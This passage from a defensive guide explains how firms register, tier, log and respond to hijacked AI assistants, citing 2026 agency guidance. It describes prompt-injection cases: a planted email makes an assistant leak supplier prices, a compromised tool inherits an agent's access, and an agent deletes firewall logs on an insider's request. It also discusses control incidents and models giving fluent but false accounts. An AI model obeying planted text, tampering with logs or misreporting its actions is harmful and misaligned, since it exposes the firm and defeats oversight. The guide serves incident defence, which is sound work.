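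**An assistant's tier should depend on its data and powers.** An assistant belongs in the top tier if it meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, or if it can make payments, delete records or widen access. One that reads private data but takes in no outside text and cannot act can go in the middle tier, and a chatbot with no company data can go in the bottom tier.

**Changes to an assistant need approval.** A new connection, a wider permission or a memory feature switched on by the vendor can each move an assistant up a tier. The six agencies describe an invented firm that checked its purchasing agent's permissions only on the first day. An attacker then took over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherited its access to contracts and payments. The audit logs looked normal because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity.

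A reasonable schedule is to review the top tier of tools every three months and the bottom tier once a year. Organisations should also review a tool when its owner leaves, and should remove any unused tools during reviews.

An entry for the wholesaler's email assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Email assistant, hosted by the vendor |
| Owner and deputy | Head of purchasing; office manager |
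| Who can stop it | Either of them, or the IT contractor; last practised on 3 November |
| Identity | Its own account, separate from the clerks' |
| Reads | Purchasing mailbox and delivery notes |
| Text from strangers | Yes: anyone can email the mailbox |
| Can do | Draft replies and send to approved partners; a person approves anything else |
| Extensions and servers | One MCP server for delivery tracking, fixed version |
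| Keys | One, for the tracking service; expires monthly |
| Memory | Off |
| Tier | Top |
| Logs | Exported nightly; the vendor deletes its copy after 30 days |
| Vendor's security contact | Reporting address and customer number |
| Last change and next review | 12 October, tracking server added; 12 January |

The most useful line in an emergency is probably the one about stopping it, provided that someone has practised.

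### What official guidance advises, and what binds

Most official guidance on AI agents dates from 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May. The NCSC added interim guidance in August. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) and *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) summarise the interim guidance.

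In October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. US agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for AI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, covers attackers' own agents. OWASP, an open community of security specialists, published a list of ten risks in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025).

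| Guidance | Written for | Main advice to an operator | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Organisations that design, deploy or operate agents | Keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks; maintain a register; have people approve high-impact actions | Advice |
| NCSC, August 2026 | People who build or run agents with real autonomy | Decide first how much autonomy the agent needs; give each agent its own identity; do not rely on the model's built-in safety features | Interim advice, which formal guidance will replace |
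| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Prepare, detect, respond, recover and report | Voluntary |
| CISA, November 2026 | Any organisation with a network to defend | Patch quickly, expose less to the internet, strengthen logins and limit rights | Advice; a linked directive on security updates binds US federal civilian agencies |
| OWASP, December 2025 | Builders and defenders | Check a design against ten risks | None |

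None of these documents binds a private firm that runs an assistant, but other rules do, including data protection law and, for some uses, the EU's AI Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands to grow and advises clients to keep records of how they reduced their risks (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). A customer or an insurer can also make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract.

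The government agencies agree on the need for narrow access, close monitoring and a way to stop an agent quickly. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes hijacked goals, poisoned memory, compromised suppliers and the abuse of people's trust in agents. The risks on OWASP's list match attacks that researchers or criminals have already carried out.

The six agencies would limit agents to non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that limit would rule out the wholesaler's email assistant, because the mailbox contains supplier contracts. The NCSC, one of the six, was more flexible in August and, as Heaton describes it, would let an agent act more freely if the controls are stronger. Firms will mostly follow the NCSC's more flexible approach, but the stricter limit is a good default, and an owner who departs from it should record the reason in the register.

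The October practices also don't cover hijacked assistants well. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction from its operator or an attacker. An agent that obeys a planted email is following an attacker's instructions, so a footnote excludes incidents caused primarily by prompt injection. The distinction may be useful to a laboratory studying its models, but it is less useful to a clerk who has just found a strange message, because nobody knows yet whether the instruction came from an attacker. A firm should therefore have one response plan that covers both control incidents and prompt injection.

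Three of the ten practices concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, notes that all ten are voluntary, so they give a firm no right to be told when someone else's agent has entered its systems. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

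### Records that can reconstruct an attack

When an assistant is hijacked, investigators need the text that steered it, as well as the commands an intruder ran, which they would look for after any ordinary break-in. A log that shows only "message sent" will not contain that text.

| Record | Question it answers | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What did the user ask for, and did the user write it? | A link can fill in the request, as in SearchLeak, so the attacker's text looks like the user's |
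| Content retrieved | What exact text entered the context? | A web page may change afterwards, and an answer's references may leave out the source |
| Tool calls | What did the assistant do or try to do? | The vendor's own servers may make requests that the customer cannot see |
| Approvals | Who agreed, and what did the prompt show? | The log may record a click but not the message that the person approved |
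| Settings versions | Which model, instructions, permissions, hooks and memories were in force? | The vendor may change the model or a default without notice |
| Identity | Whose access did the assistant use? | If it shares the clerk's account, its actions look like the clerk's |

Failed tool calls are also worth logging. David C points out that attackers probably have to refine their text, so a run of failed calls may reveal an attack before it works.

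Logging gaps differ between products. For example, Purview does not log changes to Copilot's memory, and Claude Code logs settings changes only if an administrator sets that up.

An operator can test whether its logs would support an investigation by planting a harmless marker in an email, having the assistant summarise it, and asking a colleague to reconstruct the event from the logs alone. A vendor's list of logging features is a poor guide to this. If the colleague cannot find the email's text or the account that the assistant used, an investigator won't find them either, and the operator knows what to request from the vendor or record itself. The Frontier Model Forum includes audit logs among the controls that organisations deploying agents can provide.

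The assistant should not be able to change its own records. The six agencies recommend keeping agents away from the logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it. In another of their hypothetical cases, an insider tells an update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Complete logs create a privacy risk. They can contain an employee's question about a medical appointment, a customer's complaint and a password that somebody pasted by mistake. Keeping all of this in one place also makes the log worth stealing. Keeping too little creates a legal risk. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from a group of UK regulators called the DRCF, warns that opaque agents may put an organisation in breach of consumer, contract or data protection law, for example when a customer cannot contest an agent's refusal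 of a refund.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two sets of records. The firm can store times, identities, tool names and file hashes for a year or more, and the full text for perhaps 90 days, with access only for named investigators. Hashes show whether a second employee received exactly the same file, without the firm keeping its contents, but the hashes won't match if the attacker changed even one character for each recipient. The firm should tell staff what it records and check that the retention periods comply with local law.

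### Responding to a suspected hijack

Suppose the clerk finds a message in the sent folder that nobody in purchasing wrote. It went to an unfamiliar recipient with supplier prices attached. The first three steps below should take about an hour.

1. **Disconnect the assistant's accounts.** Suspend its account, stop its scheduled tasks and withdraw its access on the mailbox's side as well as in the assistant's own settings. Do not delete the account or the conversation, because both may contain evidence. Nobody should ask the assistant to explain itself, since the planted text may still be in its context and its answer would prove nothing.
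2. **Preserve the records.** Export the conversation, tool calls and login records, and save any suspicious email with its full headers. Check when the vendor deletes its copy, and ask in writing for a hold on everything connected with the account. A firm that discovers a leak after five weeks may already have lost the vendor's part of the evidence.
3. **Revoke tokens.** Changing the clerk's password may leave an app's token working. Cancel every token, session and key that the assistant used, then replace any password or key that it could have read, including those in old emails.
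4. **Inspect memory and shared settings.** Look at saved memories, standing instructions, mail-forwarding rules, add-ons, MCP servers and hooks. Copy anything suspicious before removing it. A planted memory can outlast a password change. Expiry limits, which appear in the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence assistants agents*, would shorten the life of any memory that the search misses.
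5. **Find other users who received the same content.** Search mailboxes, shared folders and chats for the sender, the link, the attachment and a few distinctive phrases. Include people who never opened the email, because their assistants may have read it for them. Then search outgoing traffic for the attacker's address, which may reveal victims who received a reworded version.
6. **Work out what may have left.** Start with everything the assistant could read during the session, and cross off only what the logs rule out. If the logs are missing, the whole list stands.
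7. **Notify the vendor and the authorities.** The vendor needs the times, the account and the planted text, sent through its security channel. UK data protection law, for example, normally gives a firm 72 hours after discovery to report a personal data breach to the regulator, so the report may have to go in before the investigation ends. Suppliers whose prices leaked should hear too. In the US, the FBI launched a six-step programme called Countershift on 1 December 2026, partly to simplify the reporting of intrusions, according to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*.
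8. **Test before reconnecting.** Put the planted text into a test copy that contains only invented data, and check that the new limits hold even if the model obeys. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise put stronger containment before any return to work.

Investigators sometimes watch an intruder before acting, to learn how far the break-in extends. This is rarely worth the risk with a hijacked assistant, because the next email it reads may set off another theft. If the evidence points beyond the assistant, for instance to a changed hook in a shared repository, the firm should still disconnect the assistant but bring in specialists before resetting everything else. Otherwise, the intruder may keep a second way in.

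A firm can wait to find out whether the attacker works for a state. The answer hardly affects how the firm responds on the first day, and a small firm is unlikely to find it without help. Good records let a government agency or an outside investigator compare the incident with other cases.

### Why deleting the email is not enough

Deleting the offending email, which is many people's first instinct, may destroy the best copy of the planted text. The firm needs that copy to find other recipients, and the vendor needs it to reproduce the flaw.

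Deleting the email does little to stop the attack, because the planted text may survive in an open conversation, a saved memory or a colleague's report. If the text led to a new forwarding rule or a stolen token, the attacker no longer needs the email. Even if none of this has happened, the assistant still has the permissions that made the theft possible, so a second email can repeat it.

The firm should delete the malicious content near the end of its response, after saving a copy and searching for others. It should store the saved copy where no AI assistant indexes it. Otherwise, a clerk who asks an assistant about supplier prices next month may set off the attack again.

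### AI tools that read hostile files by design

A security team's AI assistant reads attackers' text far more often than an office assistant does, because it works all day on suspicious emails, malware and logs. Attackers can write part of a log too, for example by choosing a file name or the name that a browser reports to a website. UAC-0099 aimed its nuclear weapon comment at tools of this kind.

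These tools may also have unusual powers, such as isolating a computer, disabling an account or closing an alert. A hijacked tool could close a critical alert, or cause damage without any malware by locking the finance department out on payday.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on agents for cyber defence that includes live monitoring, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt the agent. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds human approval for high-impact actions, isolation and a gradual increase in autonomy. This advice is close to that for any other agent, and an operator needs to adapt it to a tool that processes hostile text in every task.

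The most important change is to separate reading from acting. The model that examines a file should have no credentials and should return only one of a few fixed verdicts, such as "malicious", "clean" or "unsure". Ordinary software can then decide what to do next, and it should treat a refusal as "unsure". The verdict can still be wrong, so the team should plant known malware among the daily files and count how often the tool misses it.

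Responding to a hijack carries the same danger. An analyst who pastes the planted email into the firm's assistant and asks what it does gives the attacker a second chance, now with the analyst's access. The team needs a separate tool for examining such emails, with no memory and no connection to company data.

Dave Chismon gives a broader reason for caution in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, arguing that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. If an attacker's agent breaks a server, the server belongs to someone else, whereas a defender's agent works on systems that its own firm needs to keep running.

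### Nadella's comparison with insiders

Microsoft's chief executive wants companies to extend such caution to all their advanced models. In October 2026, Nadella (2026) proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies treat these models the way security teams treat insider risk, the harm that people with legitimate access can do. Nadella argues that any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and that firms have decades of practice in limiting such actors.

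Much of this matches the register and the records above. Nadella would keep the controls over access and action outside the model, and would require every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Models may check each other, but Nadella warns that this can lead to "nested black boxes", with one opaque model watching another. When a system fails, the people affected should hear about it promptly.

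Comparing AI models to insiders helps managers separate ability from authority. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) gives the example of a brilliant analyst who still does not get signing rights on the treasury account. The six agencies had given a similar warning in May, that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat while it appears to work normally.

But in other respects an assistant is unlike an employee. Fear of dismissal or prison deters some people from stealing, but it doesn't deter a model. Employees also differ from one another, so a fraudulent email that fools one may alert the next. A firm may run 500 copies of the same model, and a malicious text that works on one may work on most of them the same afternoon. The vendor can also replace the model overnight, leaving the firm with an unfamiliar one that has the same access.

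Investigating an AI agent also differs from investigating a human insider. Insider monitoring looks for changes in habits, such as large downloads at three in the morning, but an agent may do that every night as part of its normal work. An investigator can interview a human suspect and check the story against what other people saw, whereas a model asked about a theft may produce a fluent account unrelated to the cause.

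The comparison can also understate the vendor's responsibility. A firm hires its own staff, but it cannot inspect how a vendor trained a model and often cannot see what happens on the vendor's servers. Nadella writes that a provider's assurances do not relieve customers of responsibility. That is true, but he runs Microsoft, which sells both the assistants and the tools for controlling them. As a first step, Microsoft could apply the rule about evidence to Copilot's memory.
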